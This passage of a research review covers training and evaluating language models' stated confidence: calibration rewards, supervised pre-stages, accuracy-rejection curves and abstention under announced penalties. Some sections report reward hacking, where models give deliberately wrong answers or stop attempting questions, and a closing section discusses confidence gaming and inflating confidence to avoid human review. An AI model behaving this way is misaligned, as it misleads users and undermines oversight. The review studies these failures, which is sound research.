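Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with both kinds of reward. When the reward was only the Brier or log penalty, accuracy was at most 0.03% on all four question sets. Exploitable rewards that included a correctness term had more varied effects. The table shows accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some passages removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
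|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double Brier penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, because the reward favors a wrong answer only where the chance of success is low. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A reader might well prefer "Unknown" to a confident mistake, and Tan and colleagues leave open whether models should abstain in such cases. But the model also gave up on questions it could have answered, as its accuracy on medium questions fell from 42.5% to 23.2%.

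The double penalty barely affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to nearly zero on a harder set. If a model's overall accuracy is rising during training, a developer may not notice this kind of partial hacking, in which the model stops attempting some of the questions.

A safe reward doesn't guarantee successful training. Tan and colleagues tried another reward that meets all three conditions, a hybrid of the Brier and log penalties. On easy problems in the harder mathematics set, training with it gave 33% accuracy, compared with 53% for training on correctness only. Most of the other safe rewards stayed within a few points of the correctness-only result. Safe rewards can also differ in whether they penalize slight overconfidence more or less than slight underconfidence. Models trained with rewards that penalized overconfidence less tended to end up more overconfident.

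### Why confidence can stay concentrated

Training can't reinforce an honest confidence score that the model never produces, even if it would earn the most reward. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from three open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and even wrong answers mostly had high confidence.

They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR. ECE fell during training, but AUROC didn't rise, and the model continued to use only a few confidence values per question. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, an easier mathematics test, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had corrected its average confidence without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. In their final results, however, the RLCR model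 had an average AUROC of 0.82 across eight mathematics tests, compared with 0.72 before training, so its confidence had become more informative by that measure.

To explain the concentration, they treat the choice of a confidence value as a draw from a list, where value i has probability πᵢ. The update to value i's score, which determines that probability, is

πᵢ × (average reward for value i − average reward over all values)

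The factor πᵢ keeps updates small for values the model rarely states. If one value has probability 1 − ε, the updates add up to at most 2ε times the gap between the best and worst rewards.

Suppose a model has a 98% chance of stating a confidence of 0.95 and a 2% chance of stating 0.50, on a question it has a 50% chance of getting right. Counting only the Brier part of the reward, stating 0.95 earns −0.4525 on average and stating 0.50 earns −0.25, a gap of 0.2025. The bound on the total update is 2 × 0.02 × 0.2025, or 0.0081, and the actual total is 0.0079. If the model stated the two values equally often, the gap would be the same, but the total would be 0.101, about thirteen times as large, because the model would state 0.50 more often. With the original probabilities and 32 responses per question, the number Damani and colleagues used, there is a 52% chance that every response states 0.95.

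By this argument, learning starts slowly but does not necessarily fail. The formula also leaves out that a language model shares its weights across questions, so what it learns from a rare low number on one question can affect others. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a model that at first mostly stated a confidence of 8 or more out of 10, and its confidence still became widely varied and informative.

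### Broadening confidence before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised training stage that teaches the model to imitate prepared examples before reinforcement learning. They collect 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 were right, the target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one. The average target is still 0.6, the true success rate, but the model also learns to lower its confidence when its answer is wrong.

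The model got all or none of its responses right on many questions, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. To keep the model from concentrating on those two values, Wang and colleagues selected the same number of examples for each target value. The model learned to imitate the confidence in all the examples, but the reasoning only in examples with right answers.

They tested this first stage on Qwen3-8B with five reinforcement learning methods: RLCR, their version of Rewarding Doubt, CoCA, DCPO and C3RL. The last three also reward correctness and confidence together. Each cell shows the result without CalibSFT, then with it. The mathematics columns average eight tests, and the others average eight tests of general reasoning and knowledge.

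| Method | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | Brier score, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.824 → 0.863 | 0.311 → 0.232 | 0.694 → 0.713 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.811 → 0.870 | 0.251 → 0.224 | 0.699 → 0.739 |
| CoCA | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.807 → 0.856 | 0.267 → 0.229 | 0.668 → 0.712 |
| DCPO | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.782 → 0.851 | 0.329 → 0.217 | 0.681 → 0.728 |
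| C3RL | 0.281 → 0.144 | 0.684 → 0.797 | 0.455 → 0.239 | 0.622 → 0.630 |

Every figure improved, and average accuracy rose by more than a point on both groups of tests. On the tests outside mathematics, all five methods originally had average Brier scores above 0.25, so the models would have done better by always stating 50% confidence. With CalibSFT, all five averaged below 0.25.

CalibSFT without reinforcement learning was less successful. It cut ECE on the tests outside mathematics from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. The model's confidence was closer to its accuracy on average but less useful for finding errors. A wider range of confidence values gives reinforcement learning more variation to learn from, but it isn't necessarily informative in itself.

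Damani and colleagues also found that training the model before RLCR affects the results. For a version of RLCR on mathematics, they first trained the model to imitate 500 examples with a careful analysis of the solution, and AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.78. On tests outside mathematics, however, accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR, because the model often worked out the right answer and then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. A one-line warning in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

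### Confidence before and after reasoning

In a method called CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues trained models to state their confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. The target for the first number is the share of sampled responses to the question that were right. The target for the second is 1 if that particular answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

Concentration was a problem here too. Finlay and colleagues found that the first number collapsed to a handful of values early in training and never spread out again. This number has the same target in every response to a question, so if the model states similar numbers each time, the rewards barely differ. The rewards for correctness and for the second number vary much more and dominate the training. The researchers fixed this by training the first number alone at the start, for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter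 model and for 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter one.

These are the results for the second number on held-out mathematics problems, except for CoCA-lite, a simplified version of CoCA that states confidence only before reasoning:

| Model and method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, RLCR | 78.6% | 0.092 | 0.142 | 0.753 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.806 |
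| 30B, RLCR | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.110 | 0.807 |
| 30B, CALIBER | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.797 |
| 30B, CoCA-lite | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.508 |

The 30B model trained with CoCA-lite nearly learned the constant-confidence strategy. A model that always stated 82.8% would have a Brier score of 0.142 and an AUROC of 0.5. CoCA-lite would rank above RLCR on ECE alone, although its confidence was nearly useless for finding mistakes.

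CALIBER clearly beat RLCR with the smaller model, but RLCR had the better Brier score and AUROC with the larger one. Finlay and colleagues used the same test problems to choose which saved version of each model to report, so all of these figures may slightly overstate performance.

CALIBER's advantage was clearer on unfamiliar questions. With the 30B model, its ECE on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 0.025, compared with 0.130 for RLCR. Swapping the targets of its two confidence estimates raised CALIBER's ECE to 0.143, which supports the idea that each target should match the information available to the model at that point.

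On unfamiliar questions, the 7B model changed its confidence only slightly after answering, raising it by an average of 5 points when it was right and lowering it by 3.6 when it was wrong. It also remained seriously overconfident. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, it was right 5% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.163 with CALIBER. That was the best result among the methods tested with this model, but always stating 5% confidence would have scored a better 0.048.

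### Training with few graded answers

All of these methods need graded answers, which can be expensive to collect. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested how many are needed. In their method, a small component added to the model reads its internal state at the end of the question and outputs confidence as a number, rather than in words, before the model answers.

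One study compared two ways to train a model's confidence. The first used only graded answers. The second, EliCal, first trained the model to predict how much 20 sampled answers to a question would agree, then trained it on graded answers. The first step used more than 560,000 questions and needed no answer key. With 1,000 graded questions, Qwen2.5-7B's average AUROC on five familiar question sets was 0.73 with the first method and 0.84 with EliCal. With all 560,000 graded, both reached 0.86. On five unfamiliar sets, again with 1,000 graded questions, EliCal scored 0.84 and the first method 0.77.

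Ni and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few labels learns little more than its average accuracy, which would give it a low ECE but weak discrimination. Their results don't quite fit this. With few labels, the method that used only graded answers learned a fair amount about which questions were hard but didn't get the overall level of confidence right. Its AUROC was 0.73, well above a constant's 0.5, but its average ECE on the familiar sets was 0.15, while a constant 43%, the model's overall accuracy there, would have had 0.11. The suggestion is plausible in principle, because 1,000 graded answers are enough to estimate average accuracy to within a few points, while learning which questions are hard takes more examples.

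Ni and colleagues also tested Thermometer, which is a better example of low ECE with weak discrimination. It reduces overconfidence by flattening the model's probabilities. Its ECE was 0.06, about as good as EliCal's 0.05, but its AUROC was only 0.59. They explain that Thermometer lowered confidence on all questions, which brought confidence closer to average accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones.

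In the comparison on familiar sets, however, Ni and colleagues used graded test questions from those sets to choose which saved version of each model to keep, so the results depended on more than 1,000 graded answers.

### Larger models and other tasks

Most models in these experiments have between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the largest have 30 and 32 billion. Within that range, there is good evidence that calibration rewards can reduce overconfidence with little loss of accuracy, and that they often also make confidence more informative. The second effect varies a lot, with AUROCs from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B with RLCR on HotpotQA to 0.86 for Llama 3 8B with Rewarding Doubt on trivia.

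The strongest current models may respond to calibration rewards differently from small models. A first stage like CalibSFT helps when a model rarely states low confidence, but Claude Opus 4.6 already used the whole confidence scale on *ConfidenceBench*. That survey doesn't show whether Opus was trained with calibration rewards. If so, the largest models may already have the gains seen in the small-model experiments.

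Reward hacking could also change with model size, and Damani and colleagues expect it to depend on both the model and the data. A more accurate model faces fewer questions on which a wrong answer earns more than an honest attempt. But it may be quicker to find responses that exploit a badly designed reward. None of these experiments tests which effect is stronger.

The tasks were also limited, since nearly all the questions had short answers that a script or another model could check. Grading is harder for a long report or a large piece of software, and grading errors affect the confidence that a model learns. If a script often marks correct answers wrong because of their wording, as it did with two of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers in Oliveira's test, training on its grades would teach a model to give low confidence to correct answers.

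## Decisions that depend on stated confidence

The simplest way to act on stated confidence is to set a cutoff. Suppose a company has a person review every answer with a stated confidence below 80%, and the reviewer catches every mistake in those answers. This cutoff makes sense if an undetected error costs the company as much as five reviews. Accepting an answer with a chance p of being right then costs as much as 5(1 − p) reviews on average, which is more than the cost of one review whenever p is below 0.8.

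In the 100-question example, the model gets 45 of 50 easy questions right and 25 of 50 hard ones, so 30 answers are wrong. The table shows what happens to them. The last column is the number of reviews plus five times the number of missed errors.

| Stated confidence | Answers reviewed | Errors caught | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 150 |
| Always 70 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
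| 90 on easy, 50 on hard | 50 | 25 | 5 | 75 |
| 90 or 50 at random | 50 | 15 | 15 | 125 |
| 99 on easy, 80 on hard | 0 | 0 | 30 | 150 |

If the model always states 100, every error gets through, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors would have on Oliveira's twelve facts. If it always states 70, the person has to check everything. Always stating 70 is still better here, because an accurate constant leads the company to check everything or nothing, whichever is cheaper. If an error cost only as much as three reviews, the right cutoff would be 67%, and with the same constant of 70 the company would review nothing, at a cost of 90 instead of 100.

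If stated confidence is higher for answers that are more likely to be correct, using it to choose which answers to check is cheaper than checking all or none of them when an error costs between two and ten times as much as a review. Below that range, checking nothing is cheapest, and above it, checking everything is, so stated confidence makes no difference to the decision.

The overconfident model that states 99 and 80 does as badly as the one that always states 100, but the company can fix this by moving the cutoff to 85. It would then review the 50 hard questions, at a cost of 75, the same as with the honest model. No cutoff can separate the hard questions from the easy ones when a model states the same confidence for all of them.

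In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model that had stated almost full confidence on most answers, to state more realistic numbers. In two of three training runs, it learned to state 29% on about 99% of its answers. Its Brier score improved, but its confidence was still too uniform to help decide which answers to withhold. With a cutoff of 75%, the system now withheld essentially every answer, so it scored the same as a model that never answers.

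### When many answers share one number

A company can have few usable cutoffs even when a model's confidence is informative. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. Across about 870 sentences, it gave only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same clustering.

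If a company rejected the least confident 23.6% of these answers, the rest would be 97.9% accurate. If it needed 98% accuracy, the next available cutoff would reject 39.7%, because about 140 answers had the same stated confidence and had to be kept or rejected together.

Researchers often summarize this trade-off with an accuracy-rejection curve. They reject answers in order of confidence, lowest first, and plot the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected. A larger area under the curve is better. By convention, accuracy is 1 when every answer has been rejected. Tied confidence scores leave gaps in the curve, which researchers commonly fill in one of two ways. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines, as if accuracy rose steadily between cutoffs. Stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy at the same level until the next cutoff.

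The choice matters most for a constant. A model with 70% accuracy that always states 70 has only two points on its curve, 0.7 with nothing rejected and 1 with everything rejected. These are the areas for the running example:

| Stated confidence | Linear | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Always 70 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 90 on easy, 50 on hard | 0.875 | 0.80 |
| The same, plus tiny random differences | 0.84 | 0.84 |

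With linear interpolation, constant confidence gives a larger area than the model in the last row, even though that model separates easy questions from hard ones. Nearly all of the difference comes from a straight line drawn towards a point where no answers are left.

Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same problem in real comparisons. They tested five ways of measuring Qwen3-32B's confidence on four classification datasets and calculated the average area both ways. Ranks are in brackets.

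| Source of confidence | Linear | Stepwise | Answers with the five commonest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) | 100% |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) | 92% |
| Two guesses, each with a probability | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) | 93% |
| Average stated confidence over four samples | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) | 45% |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) | 0% |

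Agreement among samples fell from first place to last. Its stepwise area was only slightly better than the 0.652 for random confidence, and its AUROC was 0.57, so last place is the more believable result. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend stepwise interpolation for this reason. Stepwise interpolation is slightly harsh, because a company could break ties by rejecting a random part of a tied group. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026), which filters out doubtful claims, similarly adds a small random amount to each stated score so that it can reach any target even though the scores cluster on a few values.

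Merdjanovska and colleagues' own remedy is the weighted average over digits described earlier. If the model gives the first digit an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, and then writes a 5, the confidence is 93 instead of 95. On the film reviews, this raised the number of different values from 8 to 630. Averaged over the four datasets, the stepwise area rose from 0.713 to 0.736, which matched the result of averaging four samples with about a quarter of the computation.

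Part of this gain may come from having fewer ties. In the running example, tiny random differences raised the stepwise area from 0.80 to 0.84 without adding any information. AUROC, which random tie-breaking doesn't improve when ties count half, rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. On the film reviews, the weighted numbers would let a company reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of answers instead of 39.7%. But the published figures imply that the 140 tied answers included about seven errors, so rejecting tied answers at random would have reached 98% with about 26% of answers rejected on average. The finer numbers make it easier to set a cutoff, but there is little evidence here that they put the tied answers in a better order.

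### Recalibration keeps the same order

A company with some graded answers could recalibrate its model by replacing each stated number with one closer to the actual success rate. Whether this helps depends on what was wrong with the original numbers. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. The probabilities that seven open models assigned to the answer letters had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

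Grimbly then measured what share of African-language questions a model could answer, most confident first, without exceeding its own error rate in English. The average was 7.6%. Lower accuracy explains part of this. If a model is right on 70% of the English questions and 35% of the African-language ones, even a perfect ordering would let it answer only half of the African-language questions. For every 100 questions, it would give 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones, which matches its English error rate of 30%. For the real models, a perfect ordering would have allowed 50.8%. The rest of the shortfall, from 50.8% to 7.6%, arose because the models' confidence didn't rank right answers above wrong ones.

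Grimbly recalibrated the confidence values with Platt scaling, which passes each one through a single S-shaped curve fitted to graded answers. ECE fell from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share of questions that the models could answer stayed at 7.5% on the held-out half of the data. For the same models' stated confidence, ECE also fell, to 0.04, while AUROC stayed near chance.

The recalibration curve always rises, so an answer that had a higher confidence than another before recalibration still does afterwards. A company could therefore use a cutoff on the old numbers to select any group of answers that it can select with a cutoff on the new ones. If every answer has the same confidence, recalibration can only change that one number, which may switch the company from checking no answers to checking all of them.

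That switch can be valuable when the cutoff is fixed in advance. Recalibrating the overconfident model's confidence levels of 99 and 80 to 90 and 50 would cut the cost in the review example from 150 to 75 with the cutoff unchanged. Grimbly's measure can't show this benefit because it uses the cutoff that turns out best on the same answers it scores.

Using a different curve for each type of question can change the order, because a constant confidence then becomes a different number for each type, as in the Qwen2.5 audit. Grimbly fit a separate curve for each language but also measured the share of answerable questions within each language, so the separate curves couldn't raise that share.

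The difference between languages may not be caused by language itself. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, AUROC was only 0.54, so confidence was also a poor guide in English when the questions were hard enough.

### Announced penalties

So far a company has made the decision, but a model can also decide for itself whether to answer. Its decision should then depend on the penalty for a wrong answer. In RiskEval, a test from *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the prompt states that penalty. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and abstaining earns 0. As in the quiz that Tan and colleagues used to build rewards, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above a threshold, which here is λ / (1 + λ). A penalty of 4 gives a threshold of 80%, and a penalty of 100 gives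 99%.

The prompt gives the payoffs but not the threshold, and requires a confidence number along with the answer. Ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and a set of school mathematics problems, with penalties from 0.1 to 100.

Neither stated confidence nor abstention changed much with the penalty. An honest model's confidence should stay the same, because a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right, but abstention should have risen steeply. On GPQA with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 nano stated an average confidence of 67.5%, far below the required 91%, and its decisions to answer or abstain agreed with its stated confidence on only 0.5% of the questions. Adding an instruction to use stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference for any model.

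Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, keeping an answer only if its stated confidence was high enough. They divided the points by 1 + λ so that large penalties don't dominate the average. The table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more.

| Model | Average confidence | Score, model decides | Score, threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.8% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
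| GPT-5 mini | 67.0% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 50.6% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76.1% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

The threshold helped every model, but all ten still scored below zero, the score for never answering. GPT-5 nano improved most because its low confidence ruled out nearly all its answers. These gains show that the models answered too often, but they are little evidence of whether confidence identified which answers to keep. On GPQA, averaged over all penalties, the threshold raised GPT-5 mini's score from 0.252 to 0.320, which is better than never answering. But a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy could have produced part of this gain, because the model would then answer every question when the penalty is low and none when it is high.

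One possible explanation for RiskEval's results is that the models failed to work out the threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* removes that step by telling models to answer only if they are more than a given percentage confident. Abstention rose with the threshold in GPT-4o and three other models, but they followed the instruction loosely. At a threshold of 46%, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer even when its confidence, measured from recalibrated token probabilities, was 80%. Abstention also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Gemma 3 27B almost never abstained at thresholds below 80% with the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold.

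Moon separated the effect of wording from that of the threshold in twelve versions of small open models. The prompt stated both a threshold and a matching scoring rule. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, abstention had little room to rise further, and raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, abstention had more room to rise, but the same increase in threshold lowered it by 5.5 points. Some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their estimate of being right stayed the same.

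Larger models may do better. Moon reports that four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues had tested with the same scoring rule did abstain more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below a model that always abstains.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reached a more favorable conclusion about models' decisions. Each model decided whether to accept each of nine programming contracts in turn, earning $1 for success and losing $1 for failure, on tasks chosen so that it could do about half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. This was an easier test than RiskEval because the stakes never changed, and the analysis also allowed each model its own degree of caution.

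Some models adapted to experience. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. Its stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, and its AUROC didn't improve, meaning it got no better at telling which contracts it could complete. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior.

### Paying for "I don't know"

RiskEval gives no points for abstaining. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried a prompt that does. It offers 1 point for a right answer, takes 1 away for a wrong one and gives 0.4 for "I don't know", so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only above 70% confidence. The prompt also asks the model to state its confidence and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The points appear only in the prompt and are not used to train the model.

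A model can make fewer errors simply by refusing more questions. To check for this, Zong and colleagues asked for a best guess after every "I don't know", which let them compare the share of wrong answers the model had withheld with the share of right ones. The first share minus the second is 1 if the model withholds every wrong answer and no right ones, and about 0 if it refuses at random. In the running example, a model that declines all the hard questions withholds 25 of 30 wrong answers and 25 of 70 right ones, so the difference is 0.48.

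The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure ones.

| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong among answered | Withheld wrong minus withheld right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without stated confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

Asking the model for its confidence had a large effect. When it wasn't asked, it withheld three quarters of its answers, including many right ones. This suggests that stating a confidence number can help a model decide more selectively which answers to withhold, even if nobody uses the number afterwards.

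For GPT-5 mini, however, an ordinary cutoff on stated confidence worked slightly better than I-CALM. When both methods answered 56% of the questions, 32% of the answers were wrong with the cutoff and 36% with I-CALM. I-CALM was slightly better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and much better for Llama 3 8B. The paper's headline improvement of 28.7% over the cutoff is the average of the three models' percentage changes (about −8%, 16% and 78%), so it comes mostly from Llama.

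Zong and colleagues multiplied each payoff by 100 in turn and found that raising the reward for abstaining had a far larger effect than raising the reward for a right answer or the penalty for a wrong one. If the model had been calculating expected points, the higher penalty should have had a large effect too, because answering would then score better on average than abstaining only above 99.4% confidence. The model seems to have responded more to the suggestion that "I don't know" was a good answer than to the arithmetic.

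Announcing the payoffs also lowered the ECE of GPT-5 mini's stated confidence from 0.17 to 0.10 over all questions. This may not be an exception to RiskEval's finding that confidence doesn't respond to incentives, because the figure includes the best guesses that the model gave after declining to answer, many of them with a confidence of around 30%. Having just said "I don't know" may have lowered its confidence in these guesses, whatever the payoffs were.

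### Confidence and the later choice

If stated confidence guides a model's decisions, it should predict them. In Kumaran's two-stage study, the models rated their confidence in an answer before they knew they would choose whether to show or withhold it. The ratings still predicted that choice better than they predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC across all combinations of model, question set and prompt. The difference was about as large for four reasoning models as for the others, and it persisted when Kumaran removed a warning about mistakes from the prompt.

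Stated confidence would predict a model's choices somewhat better than it predicts correctness even if it were an honest estimate of correctness. Suppose the model that states 90 on easy questions and 50 on hard ones shows every answer rated above 80 and withholds the rest. Its confidence then predicts perfectly which answers it shows, with an AUROC of 1, but its AUROC for correctness is still 0.74, a difference of 0.26.

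But Kumaran also found that the part of stated confidence not shared with token probabilities still predicted the choice but not correctness, which a simple cutoff on an honest estimate wouldn't explain. Similarly, a probe reading Gemma 4 31B's activations just after its answer, before any mention of the choice, predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with only about 0.66.

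A company that routes answers by stated confidence may therefore be measuring partly how willing the model is to stand by an answer. That willingness is related to whether the answer is correct, since every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. But the difference was sometimes small, ranging from 3 to 22 percentage points among the non-reasoning models.

Constant confidence can also hide differences in this willingness. Gemma 4 31B stated 100 on more than 98% of the MMLU-Pro questions, but every model in that test withheld at least 6% of its answers. Gemma must therefore have withheld some answers it had rated at 100, so asking it to choose revealed doubt that its stated confidence did not show.

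### Is flat confidence deliberate gaming?

Oliveira calls the flatness deductions "anti-gaming penalties". Gaming a score would mean choosing confidence numbers to suit a known or guessed scoring rule. Always stating 100 is a poor way to do this, since a constant equal to the model's accuracy scores better unless the model is always right. A constant near 100 is therefore better evidence of overconfidence than of gaming.

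The experiments with announced payoffs don't suggest careful strategy either. The models in RiskEval kept answering when this lost them points, and the models in Moon's experiments responded much more to a line about the reply format than to the threshold. Models that miss such simple ways to score better are unlikely to be working out that stating a constant confidence does well under ECE, which most prompts don't mention.

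This evidence is indirect. In RiskEval and *I-CALM*, the points depended on the answer and whether the model abstained, so a model could not gain points by changing its stated confidence. These studies can show whether models respond to incentives in general but not whether they would manipulate a confidence score. Some models did respond in the experiments with instructed thresholds and programming contracts, and a stronger model might respond more precisely.

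In some settings, a model would also gain by overstating its confidence. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyzes in theory how a system gains by inflating its reported confidence when it may act only if that confidence is high enough. In the review example, a model rewarded for avoiding review would do best by always stating more than 80%. A model trained on such a reward could learn to do this without any plan to deceive, just as models trained on the Brier penalty alone learned to give wrong answers with a confidence of 0.

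A direct test would put the same questions to the same model several times, announcing a different confidence scoring rule each time, such as ECE, the Brier score or Oliveira's deductions. If the model stated more uniform confidence under ECE and more varied confidence under the deductions while its answers stayed the same, that would be good evidence of deliberate adaptation. None of these studies ran this test.
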